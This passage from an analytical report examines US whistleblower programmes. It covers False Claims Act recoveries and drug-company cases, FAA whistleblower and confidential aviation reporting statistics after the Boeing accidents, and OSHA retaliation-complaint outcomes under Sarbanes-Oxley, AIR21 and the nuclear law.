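The 2025 figure includes a $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen, a drug maker owned by Johnson & Johnson, which accounts for about 70% of that year's recoveries in declined cases (a calculation). Janssen has appealed, so the money may never be collected, and none had been when the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* appeared. The law promises whistleblowers at least 25% of the money collected in declined cases. Their payments in 2025 came to $44 million, or 2% of the reported recoveries, which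 also suggests that much of the money had not been collected. According to Sidley's *FY 2025 FCA Settlements and Judgments Statistics Show Highest Recoveries Ever* (2026), another verdict, of about $950 million, also helped to lift the health-care total from $1.8 billion in 2024 to $5.7 billion in 2025. That year's record recoveries therefore depended partly on two jury verdicts.

### Drug companies within the health figures

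The official table groups drug companies with hospitals, clinics, insurers and everyone else who receives public health money, so it can't show how many drug-company employees sue each year.

*Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) covers 17 qui tam cases against drug makers, identified with help from Justice Department officials, that settled between January 2001 and March 2009. The settlements add up to about $6.3 billion, with a median of $335 million (calculations). Over roughly the same period, fiscal 2001 to 2009, qui tam suits across health care recovered $9.3 billion, and whistleblowers filed 2,058 new ones. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since a settlement can include criminal fines and payments to states that the official table omits, but a small number of drug cases clearly produced a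 large part of the money.

Eight of the 17 cases mainly concerned promoting drugs for unapproved uses, and another eight concerned false prices or unpaid rebates. In the remaining case, Serono allegedly paid kickbacks and falsified a body-composition test so that patients would appear to need its drug. None of the cases was about how medicines were made.

Settlement size did not depend much on the danger to patients. Cell Therapeutics paid $11 million after being accused of suppressing data about a dangerous side effect and manipulating studies of whether its cancer drug worked. TAP paid $875 million over an inflated price. This is to be expected, because the law multiplies the government's financial loss, but it makes dollars recovered a poor measure of how much a whistleblower programme improves safety.

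### What happened to 26 whistleblowers

Kesselheim and colleagues traced 42 whistleblowers in the 17 cases and interviewed 26 of them. Of those 26, 22 had worked for the company they sued, and 18 of these insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally by talking to superiors, filing a complaint, or both. Managers dismissed the complaints of 12 insiders and told them to do as instructed.

Only six of the 26 had set out to bring a qui tam suit. The others had consulted a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or sued because family or friends encouraged them. All 26 said the reward had not motivated them. Eleven cited integrity, seven public health, seven justice and five protecting themselves from blame, and some gave more than one reason. Such complete agreement about the reward is a little hard to believe, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have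 given the answers that sounded best.

Eighteen of the 22 insiders said that the company had pressured them. Five said they had lost their jobs, and five said the company had kept them from getting or holding jobs elsewhere. Some described subtler methods, such as a sales territory redrawn to include more difficult doctors. At least eight reported devastating financial losses. Thirteen interviewees reported stress-related health problems. The four outsiders reported no comparable trouble.

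Everyone in the sample eventually received money, from $100,000 to $42 million after fees and taxes, with a median of $3 million. Most still thought the payment was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Only two of the 22 insiders stayed in the drug industry. Yet 22 of the 26 whistleblowers felt that their actions were important.

All 17 cases in the study ended in a settlement, so the sample excludes people whose suits failed. They may have suffered the same hardships and received nothing. This is a more serious limitation than the small sample. Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) dismissed the study as a summary of conversations with 26 people, a description that fits most interview studies.

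### Larger rewards and weaker suits

Critics argue that rewards encourage baseless accusations and tempt employees to bypass their own company. Dey and colleagues tested both claims using three appeal-court rulings, from 1994, 2002 and 2007, that raised the likely reward in only some parts of the United States. The 2002 ruling, for example, let whistleblowers win more than the damages alleged in their first complaint. The researchers compared the change in suits in the affected courts with the change elsewhere.

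The affected courts received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department's average investigation took 36.5% longer, the share of suits it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. Whistleblowers were no less likely than before to have complained internally first.

The shares of suits joined and settled are better evidence of the suits' strength than the length of investigations, since a longer investigation could also mean that a suit was more complicated. If all the extra suits had been worthless, a joining rate of 25% would have fallen to about 23% (a calculation), but it rose. The researchers found no drop in suits elsewhere, which suggests that lawyers weren't simply moving good cases to the friendlier courts.

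They also compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex, similar age and similar position. One, five and ten years later, the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. Incomes were estimated from the median in each person's neighbourhood. The expected reward was about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for about 21 years, ignoring interest. That reward is far below the $3 million median in the drug-company interviews because it allows for the many suits that end without a payment, and because the drug cases were unusually large.

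According to the best available evidence, larger rewards lead employees to file somewhat more suits, of no lower quality. This may not apply to data miners, because the suits in the study predate the surge in data miners' filings, and a data-mining firm does not face an employee's risk of losing a job by filing. The Justice Department says it welcomes data miners' contributions but will give priority to those who can explain how they check their findings and why the patterns they detect reliably indicate fraud.

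### Ranbaxy: nearly eight years from report to settlement

Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug makers, sold generic medicines in the United States. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a manager there, found that the company had fabricated test data in its applications to regulators. He reported this within the company, resigned in 2005 and then wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. The intervals in the table are calculated.

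| Date | Event | Time since the report |
|---|---|---:|
| August 2005 | Thakur reports to the FDA | – |
| February 2006 | The FDA inspects a Ranbaxy factory at Paonta Sahib, in northern India | 6 months |
| April 2007 | Thakur files a sealed qui tam suit | 1 year 8 months |
| September 2008 | The FDA blocks imports of more than 30 drugs from two factories | 3 years 1 month |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy settles, and its US subsidiary pleads guilty to seven felonies | 7 years 9 months |

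Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million, of which $350 million settled civil claims and the rest was a criminal fine and forfeiture. Thakur received about $48.6 million.

In the official statistics, his suit belongs among the 365 filed in fiscal 2007 and the civil recovery in fiscal 2013. His August 2005 report is not counted in either year. A programme that counted inspections could have reported a result within six months of that report, but one that counted only money would have had no result to report for almost eight years, even though the FDA had blocked the drugs long before then.

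The delay was long but not extraordinary. In the interview study by Kesselheim and colleagues, cases took an average of 4.9 years from filing to closure, with a range of one to nine years. These figures exclude the months or years before filing when employees complained to managers or regulators.

### Reports to the medicines regulator

Thakur's report is easy to trace because he later sued. It is much harder to find out what happens to employees who only contact the FDA. The agency publishes inspection results and warning letters by company, but generally does not identify what prompted an inspection, which may be an employee's report, a patient's complaint or the ordinary schedule.

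The FDA also publishes a very large database of reported side effects, but these reports concern harm to patients and most come through manufacturers, so they cannot show how many employees report misconduct. The agency appears to have no regular series like the NRC's that tracks workers' reports about clinical trials or factories from receipt to outcome. Britain's medicines regulator, by comparison, must publish yearly totals of the reports it receives from workers.

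### Retaliation claims that no agency counts

Brook Jackson's case shows that a report about a clinical trial may leave little trace. Ventavia, which ran three sites in Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial, hired her as a regional director in September 2020. Judge Willett wrote in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026) that she repeatedly told her supervisors about departures from the trial's rules and recommended pausing enrolment. About two weeks after she started, she reported her concerns to the FDA. Ventavia dismissed her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit".

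Jackson filed a sealed suit in January 2021 against Ventavia, Pfizer and a research contractor. The government at first declined to join. The court dismissed her first complaint but allowed her to file another, and the government then joined only to have the suit dismissed. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden several agencies. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in November 2026. No trial tested whether her account of the vaccine data was correct.

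She had also sued Ventavia for retaliation. The False Claims Act lets workers take such a claim to federal court without first complaining to an agency. The worker must plausibly allege that she was trying to stop false claims on the government, that her employer knew this, and that it punished her for it. The trial judge ruled that Jackson had not adequately alleged the first two, so her claim failed before any court heard evidence about why Ventavia dismissed her. The ruling suggests that the law may not protect even a worker who reports promptly to the FDA, unless she connects her report to fraud against the government.

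Because such claims go straight to court, OSHA does not log them or make merit findings. The Justice Department also leaves money paid for retaliation out of its figures for whistleblowers' shares. The official table includes Jackson's suit among the 598 qui tam suits filed in fiscal 2021 but does not show that she lost her job.

Counting retaliation requires reading the court files, which Dey and colleagues did for employee suits whose documents they could obtain. More than a third of employees said that the company had fired them, about 16% reported harassment, 10% threats and 6% demotion. Dey and colleagues found no retaliation in 21% of cases, so by subtraction about 79% involved some. That is close to the 82% of drug-company insiders who told interviewers about pressure from their employers.

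These figures count allegations, often made by people seeking money from the employer they accused, so they can't be compared with the 3% of retaliation cases that NRC investigators substantiated.

### Whether private suits are constitutional

The government's power to end Jackson's suit also matters in a dispute about whether the Constitution allows qui tam suits. Article II gives executive power to the president and sets out how officers of the United States are appointed. Opponents of qui tam suits argue that whistleblowers who bring them are in effect unappointed prosecutors, because they sue in the government's name, choose whom to sue and can bind the government by the result.

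Judge Kathryn Mizelle, in Florida, accepted this argument in September 2024 and became the first federal judge to strike down the qui tam provisions. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had brought the suit, accusing her employer and several insurers of exaggerating patients' health risks to obtain higher Medicare payments.

Mondaq's *FCA At A Crossroads* describes the appeal hearing, where government lawyers joined Zafirov's in defending the law. They said that qui tam suits date from the early Republic, that whistleblowers hold no continuing office, and that they have no authority beyond filing a sealed complaint. The companies replied that whistleblowers pursue cases the government has declined to join as they see fit, without meaningful oversight.

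On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reversed Mizelle's decision. As National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* explains, the judges found that a whistleblower is not an officer because her role lasts for one case, is personal to her, and pays a single award only if the case succeeds. The rules on appointments therefore do not apply to her. The court sent two other arguments back to Mizelle: that private suits take executive power from the president, and that they prevent him from ensuring that the laws are faithfully carried out.

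These arguments look harder to answer, because they concern who controls the suit, not whether the whistleblower holds an office. The best reply is that the government can step in and seek to end a case, as it did with Jackson's. That reply is weaker when the government declines a suit and then leaves it alone for years. If courts barred only declined suits, the loss would be 13% of all qui tam recoveries since 1987 but 43% of those for fiscal 2025, including the uncollected Janssen judgment (calculations).

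Qui tam suits remain lawful for now. As of November, every federal appeal court to consider the appointments question had upheld them (Chenery, 2026, *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered*). Three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about the suits or interest in hearing the issue, and the Court needs four votes to take a case. Janssen has raised the constitutional question in its appeal to the Third Circuit. The judges have heard arguments but referred the parties to mediation, so a settlement could end the case without a ruling.

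## Aviation, 2000 to 2026

The main US law for aviation whistleblowers forbids airlines and their contractors to punish workers who report safety violations, but it pays no rewards. Congress passed it in 2000 as part of the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21). Most people who report hazards in American aviation instead use confidential systems, which receive hundreds of times as many reports and give people some protection from punishment for their own mistakes.

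### One dismissal, two investigations

If an airline dismisses a mechanic who complained about a bad repair, he has 90 days under AIR21 to file a retaliation complaint with OSHA. OSHA investigates the dismissal, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) investigates the repair. The agencies work separately but coordinate closely, according to the FAA's *Office of Audit and Evaluation Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2020* (2021).

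The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation screens the safety claims for a "substantial likelihood" that someone broke a federal aviation safety rule (FAA, *Office of Audit and Evaluation Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2016*, 2016). If an industry worker's claim passes, the office usually sends it to the FAA division that oversees the company, such as Flight Standards for airlines or Aircraft Certification for manufacturers. That division reports back to the office, which keeps the case open until any corrective action is complete. A weakness of this process is that the investigating division may be the one that missed the problem.

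Two entries in the FAA's *Office of Audit and Evaluation Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2019* (2022) show how the FAA and the Labor Department divide whistleblower cases. In December 2018 a cabin crew member reported being disciplined for making passengers follow safety instructions, and the FAA found a violation. In March 2019 a cabin crew member, probably the same one, reported being suspended for enforcing the rules. The FAA found no violation this time, but that did not settle whether the suspension was retaliation, which is for the Labor Department to decide.

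A violation does not always lead to a fine, because the FAA prefers corrective steps to penalties for unintentional breaches caused by simple mistakes or flawed procedures. A report can also improve safety even if its main allegation fails. In 2016, FAA investigators checked the paperwork for more than 50 international flights after an airline employee alleged that dispatchers were choosing unsuitable alternate airports. No flight had left with the wrong alternate, but captains had caught two dispatch errors before departure, and the airline changed its dispatch system.

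### The FAA's yearly counts

The next table draws on the three documents above and on the FAA's *Office of Audit and Evaluation Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2018* (2018), its *Annual Report to Congress* (2022) for fiscal 2021 and its *Annual Report to Congress* (2023) for fiscal 2022. Some figures in the last column are calculated.

| Fiscal year | Reports received | Referred for investigation | Violation | No violation | Open or other |
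|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 201 | 115 | 36 | 50 | 29 |
| 2018 | 184 | 89 | 25 | 43 | 21 |
| 2019 | 192 | 98 | 21 | 26 | 51 |
| 2020 | 162 | 87 | 22 | 18 | 47 |
| 2021 | 146 | 57 | 12 | 22 | 23 |
| 2022 | 154 | 70 | 15 | 22 | 33 |

The 36 violations for 2016 are inferred, because the FAA described those cases only as awaiting corrective action. The 2018 row covers reports from outside the FAA, while the other rows include some from its own employees.

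From 2018 to 2022 the FAA found 95 violations. That is 11% of the reports it received, 24% of those it referred for investigation, and 42% of those in which it had decided whether there was a violation (all calculations). The 42% is the best available estimate of how often an investigated report is right, although the rate might differ for unfinished cases.

Malone's analysis for the Seattle Times, *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*, gives a much gloomier figure. Of 728 safety reports from 2020 to 2023, 8.5% led to a finding of a violation, and the FAA dismissed nearly four in ten before any fact-finding. Both figures are useful, but the article's claim that more than 90% "ended with no violation found" isn't quite right, because some cases were still open. Of the 214 reports the FAA referred from 2020 to 2022, 100 were still under investigation or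 review when it published its tables (calculated from those tables). Each table covers only that year's reports, so the series never shows how the open cases ended.

Subtracting the FAA's totals for 2020 to 2022 from Malone's 728 leaves 266 reports for fiscal 2023, 73% more than the year before. If he used the same totals, the number of reports was already rising quickly before the Boeing accident of January 2024.

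Several entries in the FAA's list can concern the same matter, as in the NRC's figures. The FAA lists four disclosures by its employees, all dated 4 February 2022, alleging that officials overlooked serious safety failings at a passenger airline, and each counts as a violation. The first has the same case number as a letter about Southwest Airlines from the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that takes disclosures from federal employees. In that case, the FAA had used Southwest's own analysis to decide that the airline only had to report aircraft weight errors of more than 1,500 pounds. In 2021 Southwest agreed to pay a $200,000 penalty, with another $3.72 million deferred until it corrected the problem.

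The FAA's tables also contain at least one mistake. The sources of the 57 reports referred in 2021 add up to 70.

### The hotline and the Special Counsel

The FAA also runs a hotline, which anyone can use, including passengers and the police. Hotline referrals for investigation or other action rose by over 130%, from 2,662 in fiscal 2016 to more than 6,164 in fiscal 2021, while whistleblower reports fell by 27% (both percentages are calculations). People were evidently willing to contact the FAA, but less so through the whistleblower programme.

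Part of the explanation is that the whistleblower programme has narrower criteria for accepting reports. According to an FAA spokesman quoted by Malone, the agency turns away reports if it doesn't believe that making them put the worker's job at risk. A mechanic with a serious safety concern may therefore not count as a whistleblower if their boss is supportive.

FAA employees who go to the Special Counsel have a much higher success rate. According to older figures in AVweb's *FAA Needs To Heed Whistleblowers*, the Special Counsel had received 89 aviation safety disclosures from FAA staff since 2007 and referred 44 for investigation. The Transportation Department, the FAA's parent, substantiated 39 of the 44 at least in part, which is 89% of the referrals and 44% of all the disclosures (the 44% is this report's calculation). The Special Counsel screens disclosures before referring them, which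 probably accounts for much of the difference from the FAA's own rate.

An FAA medical officer recently alleged that too few staff were reviewing the medical certificates that outside doctors issue to pilots and others. The FAA concluded that the allegations were unsubstantiated but increased its medical officers from 52 to 78, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes*. A table of violations would count this disclosure as a failure despite the added staff. The Special Counsel disagreed with the FAA's conclusion and recommended the employee for a monetary award (Government Executive, 2026).

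### Congress after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and led to several congressional investigations. A December 2020 report by the Senate Commerce Committee, based partly on information from more than 50 whistleblowers, accused the FAA of retaliating against employees who raised safety concerns.

The committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*, published in December 2021 under a new chair, is based on the accounts of seven people from the FAA and the industry. Committee staff concluded that engineers were under undue pressure during certification, the process by which the FAA approves an aircraft design, and that the agency's oversight of that process had eroded. The accounts suggest that managers can discourage a technical objection long before it is counted as a report, but seven selected accounts can't show how often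 the FAA mishandled reports.

Between the two reports, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. It explicitly extended AIR21 to aircraft manufacturers, whose employees had previously relied for protection on their employer's status as an airline contractor or subcontractor. It also created a whistleblower ombudsman and renamed the FAA's audit office to emphasise whistleblower protection. The FAA proposed keeping the old name to avoid confusion, and gave a unit within the office a name similar to the one in the Act.

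The FAA appointed the ombudsman in August 2022, about 20 months after the law passed. According to the FAA, eight employees consulted the new office by the end of September, seven of them about retaliation, and the ombudsman advised five to go to the Special Counsel. The total reached 20 by the end of 2023, Malone found. So far the ombudsman seems mainly to refer employees to other offices.

The law left decisions about safety reports with the FAA. Tom Devine, a lawyer for whistleblowers, told Malone that his organisation advises people to avoid the FAA's programme because the administrator makes the final decision and agency lawyers take part. The FAA replied that the law forbids its administrator to block an investigation. Both can be true, since the administrator may still decide what to do about the findings. In 2024 Congress added civil penalties for retaliation and a peer review of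 the audit office, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Report Details FAA's Overwhelmed System for Airline Safety Whistleblowers*.

### Boeing reports after the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. From that day to the end of May, the FAA received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). The daily rate, calculated from these figures, was about 28 times higher than in 2023.

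Submissions to Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting channel, also rose by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024 compared with the same months of 2023, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024). The company called this a sign of progress towards a robust reporting culture. The increase followed an accident in which a hole opened in a Boeing airliner, so it also suggests that employees already had concerns to report before the accident.

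Workers also had more encouragement to report, so the surge doesn't measure how far conditions in the factories had worsened. Malone reports that after the accident Boeing asked employees to use Speak Up or the FAA's process. In *FAA Oversight of Boeing's Broken Safety Culture*, Whitaker (2024), then the FAA's administrator, also publicly encouraged reports and told senators that his agency had put more inspectors in the factories, partly to hear from workers directly.

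The earlier MAX crashes had no comparable effect on the whistleblower programme. Reports from outside the FAA that it referred for investigation fell from 89 in fiscal 2018 to 79 in 2019 (the second figure is a calculation), although hotline referrals rose by a third. Referred reports from manufacturing workers rose from 8 in 2018 to 15 in 2019 and 21 in 2020, but there had been 23 in 2016. One possible reason for the difference is that the door-plug accident concerned work on the factory floor, while public attention after the crashes centred on a design fault that few assembly workers could have known about.

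No published figure shows how many of the 126 reports the FAA confirmed. The law requires a yearly report on the whistleblower programme, but the newest one on the FAA's *Reports to Congress* list, as of June 2026, covers fiscal 2023, which ended before the accident. The FAA capped 737 MAX production and ordered Boeing to write a plan to fix its quality problems, but Whitaker linked these measures to the accident and to what inspectors then found, not to the whistleblower reports, so they don't show what came of those reports.

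### New warnings or old ones

A surge in reports after an accident could reveal problems workers had kept to themselves or repeat problems the regulator already knew about. The best-documented Boeing cases are closer to the second.

In March 2019 a manufacturing worker told the FAA about structural gaps in the Boeing 787. The FAA closed the case without finding a violation. That same year, after reports of problems with shimming (filling small gaps between aircraft parts), the FAA required Boeing to assess its practices across the company. Boeing stopped production and reinspected aircraft. Whitaker said the FAA ordered repeated inspections of in-service 787s in 2021 and 2022. He also said that the joints were much stronger than required and that there was no immediate danger.

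In March 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) opened an inquiry into whistleblower allegations of shortcuts in assembling the 787 and 777. The problem with gaps was by then at least five years old. The FAA's entry is a single line, so it isn't clear whether the worker in 2019 prompted the company-wide assessment or described the same fault. If the entry concerned the same fault, the official count recorded a failure for a warning about a problem that later led to years of inspections.

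The door plug accident has a similar history. Malone found that since 2020 the FAA had closed investigations into issues resembling the suspected causes of the accident, such as unqualified workers doing safety-critical jobs and missing paperwork. The FAA had also found violations and acted on other reports about inspections at Boeing plants.

In March 2018, a sightseeing helicopter with open doors came down in the water in New York City and overturned. Five passengers couldn't free themselves from their restraints and died. After an industry employee raised concerns about the operator, the FAA found that its frontline inspectors had known about the restraint problem for months. The inspectors had told their managers, who did not pass the warning to the engineers and policy staff who could have assessed it.

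Other post-accident allegations remain disputed. Sam Mohawk, a Boeing quality inspector, alleged in June 2024 that the 737 MAX line was losing track of defective parts, which might have ended up in aircraft. Boeing told Malone that two internal investigations found no evidence of that, but also called his disclosure useful. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), however, called the mismanagement of such parts "alarming" in a memo that month and described a culture that does too little to deter retaliation.

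These cases are a poor sample of the 126 reports, because long histories of ignored warnings attract journalists and senators. Still, they give a regulator a reason to compare each new report with its closed cases. A repeated allegation may be a duplicate, but it may also mean that the first investigation missed something or that the repair didn't last. The FAA's screening rules list duplicates and previously investigated matters among the reports that need no further investigation, which saves time but could hide either problem.

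### Confidential reporting since 1976

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the US national system for confidential reports about aviation safety. The FAA tried to run a similar scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has run the ASRS since 1976 because it has no power to punish pilots. The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now receives roughly 100,000 in a typical year, mostly from pilots but also from air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

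A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence by reporting the error to NASA within ten days. The FAA can still record a violation if it learns of the error from another source. The protection from penalties does not cover deliberate acts, crimes, accidents or a lack of qualifications. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. FAA rules also stop the agency from using the report as evidence against the pilot, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

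At NASA, experienced aviation analysts read each report and look first for urgent hazards. They may call the reporter for details. They then remove identifying information, add selected reports to a public database and send warnings to the FAA or others who can fix the problem. They don't investigate whether the reports are true. The reports lead to safety alerts, research and changes to things such as charts, procedures and training.

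The airlines' joint programmes, Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), can do more about an individual event because the people who review reports can act on it directly. A committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report and tries to decide unanimously. If it accepts a report, the employee may need extra training but generally escapes punishment by the airline or the FAA. The committee rejects reports of deliberate recklessness, crimes, drug or alcohol use and falsification. There appears to be no regular public total for these programmes.

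Some aviation workers have reported retaliation despite legal protection. In fiscal 2021 a mechanic told the FAA that his airline retaliated after he used an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to report an unsafe aircraft. An air ambulance pilot said his employer suspended him for reporting training problems through its safety management system. In fiscal 2022 two flight attendants told the FAA that they were suspended after using their airlines' fatigue reporting schemes. The FAA found no safety violation in three of the four cases, and the pilot's was still open. These outcomes don't establish whether the employers retaliated.

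### Why the volumes differ so much

The ASRS receives several hundred times as many reports as the FAA's whistleblower programme, but this does not mean that aviation has several hundred hidden hazards for each one reported to the programme.

A pilot who has just made an error can file a report with NASA in a few minutes, and doing so may save their licence, so it makes sense to file even if the event was trivial. Workers have much less incentive to bring an AIR21 case, which usually begins after their relationship with the employer has broken down, may require a lawyer and can take years to win. The confidential systems also accept reports that accuse nobody, including reports of honest mistakes, confusing instructions and near misses.

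Adding the volumes together would count some events several times. For example, two pilots might climb past their assigned altitude because they misheard a controller. If both file ASAP reports and the airline sends copies to NASA, there are four records of one mistake, none of which alleges wrongdoing. If the airline later dismisses the captain for complaining that tired crews make such mistakes, he may file an AIR21 complaint about the dismissal, and his safety claim becomes one more report at the FAA. The total is then five reports and one retaliation complaint, all possibly caused by one badly planned roster.

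After the door-plug accident, Boeing, its machinists' union in Washington state and the FAA began setting up a joint review committee for Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system, modelled on the committees at the airlines. If workers come to trust the committee, they may take fewer reports about Boeing to the FAA's whistleblower programme.

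## Retaliation complaints at the US Labor Department, 2002 to 2026

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. The Act bans retaliation against employees of listed companies who report fraud. Moberly writes in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* that advocates and academics greeted the law as the broadest protection then available to private-sector whistleblowers. One advocacy group called it "a revolution", but the group's president, Louis Clark, called it "a disaster" a few years later, according to The Employment Law Group.

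OSHA, the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, investigates retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, AIR21 (the aviation law) and the nuclear industry's law. In the six fiscal years to 2023, it upheld the complaint in 24 of 1,446 decisions under the three laws, or 1.7%. The low rate could mean that employers rarely retaliate, that they usually settle when they have, or that OSHA rarely manages to confirm retaliation.

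### What each side has to prove

A worker now has 180 days to file a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley or the nuclear law, 90 days under AIR21 and 30 days under the general workplace safety law. The Sarbanes-Oxley deadline was 90 days until Congress doubled it in 2010.

OSHA then checks for a prima facie showing. The unrecorded screening that the GAO described in 2009 applied to workplace safety complaints, but not to those under Sarbanes-Oxley, AIR21 or the nuclear law. Under these three laws, staff had to open a case even if the complaint was late or lacked a prima facie showing, and formally dismiss it unless the worker withdrew it. Dismissals under them therefore included late and incomplete complaints that would have gone unrecorded under the workplace safety law.

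The three laws share a test that favours workers, at least on paper. Suppose an accountant reports a false revenue entry in March and loses her job in May, in a round of ten redundancies. She has to show that her report was a "contributing factor" in her dismissal, but not that it was the main reason. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that a worker bringing a Sarbanes-Oxley claim need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate. If she succeeds, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her even without the report. A redundancy list with her name on it would help the employer a lot if it dated from February, before her report, but much less if it dated from April.

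The laws give OSHA 60 days to investigate a Sarbanes-Oxley or AIR21 complaint and 30 for a nuclear one. Investigators told the GAO that this was too little time. In a nuclear case, the employer may take 20 of the 30 days to send its written reply.

Either side can appeal OSHA's decision to an administrative law judge. A worker who files under Sarbanes-Oxley can take the case to federal court if the Labor Department has issued no final decision after 180 days, and a nuclear worker can do so after a year. Workers who file under AIR21 do not have this option.

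### The first Sarbanes-Oxley cases

*Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the law's first years. Workers filed 470 complaints between August 2002 and July 2005, and OSHA decided 361 of them, according to The D&O Diary. Workers won 13 of the 361, or 3.6%.

Workers did little better on appeal. Judges decided 6.5% of appeals in the worker's favour. Accounting Today's *SOX whistleblowers open to retaliation* reports six such wins, which implies, by calculation, that judges had decided about 90 appeals. The department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals from the judges' decisions, had never ruled for a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower and overturned three of the six wins.

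Moberly partly blamed OSHA and the judges for reading the law's boundaries narrowly, so that many workers lost before anyone examined why the employer had dismissed them. When OSHA did consider the employer's reasons, employers won almost 90% of the time, according to Compliance Week. Moberly took this as a sign that OSHA was also not making employers carry their share of the burden of proof.

The second argument is weaker than the first. A run of weak complaints would also produce a 90% success rate for employers, even under a test designed to help workers. In addition, workers whose cases reached that stage won about 10% of the time, nearly three times the overall rate.

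The narrow boundaries are a better explanation to test, because they later widened. In 2010 Congress extended the deadline and explicitly covered subsidiaries of listed companies. In March 2014 the Supreme Court extended protection to employees of a listed company's private contractors (National Law Review, *OSHA Sets Record Whistleblower Investigations*). Yet merit findings rose only from 1.0% of Sarbanes-Oxley decisions in fiscal 2005 to 2010 to 1.3% in 2011 to 2023 (calculations from OSHA's tables). The share would have risen more if narrow boundaries had been the main obstacle.

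### Outcomes from fiscal 2018 to 2023

The next table adds up six years of OSHA figures. "Settled" combines two of OSHA's categories, and the totals and percentages are calculations.

| Law | Decisions | Merit findings | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to court | Merit share | Merit or settled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aviation (AIR21) | 484 | 13 | 81 | 330 | 60 | 0 | 2.7% | 19% |
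| Nuclear | 159 | 2 | 43 | 91 | 17 | 6 | 1.3% | 28% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 | 156 | 466 | 83 | 89 | 1.1% | 21% |
| Railways | 1,318 | 20 | 168 | 895 | 113 | 122 | 1.5% | 14% |
| Trucking | 1,946 | 27 | 436 | 1,226 | 201 | 56 | 1.4% | 24% |
| Workplace safety | 12,957 | 105 | 3,443 | 6,966 | 2,443 | 0 | 0.8% | 27% |
| All laws | 19,003 | 203 | 4,570 | 10,808 | 3,097 | 325 | 1.1% | 25% |

A "decision" here is what OSHA calls a determination. According to an earlier edition of its tables, OSHA counts one decision per worker, so three colleagues who complain together produce three decisions. It may have stopped counting this way. In fiscal 2023, unlike in earlier years, the number of decisions equalled the number of completed cases under every law.

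The workplace safety law has the lowest merit share of the six laws, although staff could turn away its weakest complaints before recording them. One likely reason is that a merit finding under that law makes more work for the department's lawyers, who have to sue if the employer won't settle.

Workers won 1.9% of Sarbanes-Oxley decisions from 2018 to 2023, 2.2% of nuclear ones and 3.8% of aviation ones (calculations). These figures leave out settlements, withdrawals and cases moved to court so that they can be compared with Moberly's 3.6%. Sarbanes-Oxley workers therefore seem to have fared even worse recently than in the years whose results disappointed Clark, though Moberly may have classified some cases differently.

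### Two decades of counts

OSHA's older tables provide data on the programme back to fiscal 2005. The middle columns count docketed cases, which are complaints that OSHA formally opened. The calculated percentages cover decisions under all laws.

| Fiscal year | All laws | Sarbanes-Oxley | Aviation | Nuclear | Merit share | Merit or settled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2005 | 1,934 | 291 | 65 | 52 | 2.2% | 21% |
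| 2008 | 2,219 | 235 | 85 | 41 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 2011 | 2,698 | 148 | 66 | 50 | 2.4% | 30% |
| 2014 | 3,098 | 146 | 114 | 40 | 2.0% | 25% |
| 2017 | 3,303 | 186 | 106 | 53 | 1.4% | 25% |
| 2020 | 3,448 | 143 | 67 | 16 | 1.3% | 27% |
| 2023 | 3,243 | 106 | 64 | 13 | 0.6% | 24% |

The 2005 row comes from OSHA (2012), and the editions don't fully agree. For example, OSHA (2012) lists 55 merit findings for 2011, while a later edition lists 48.

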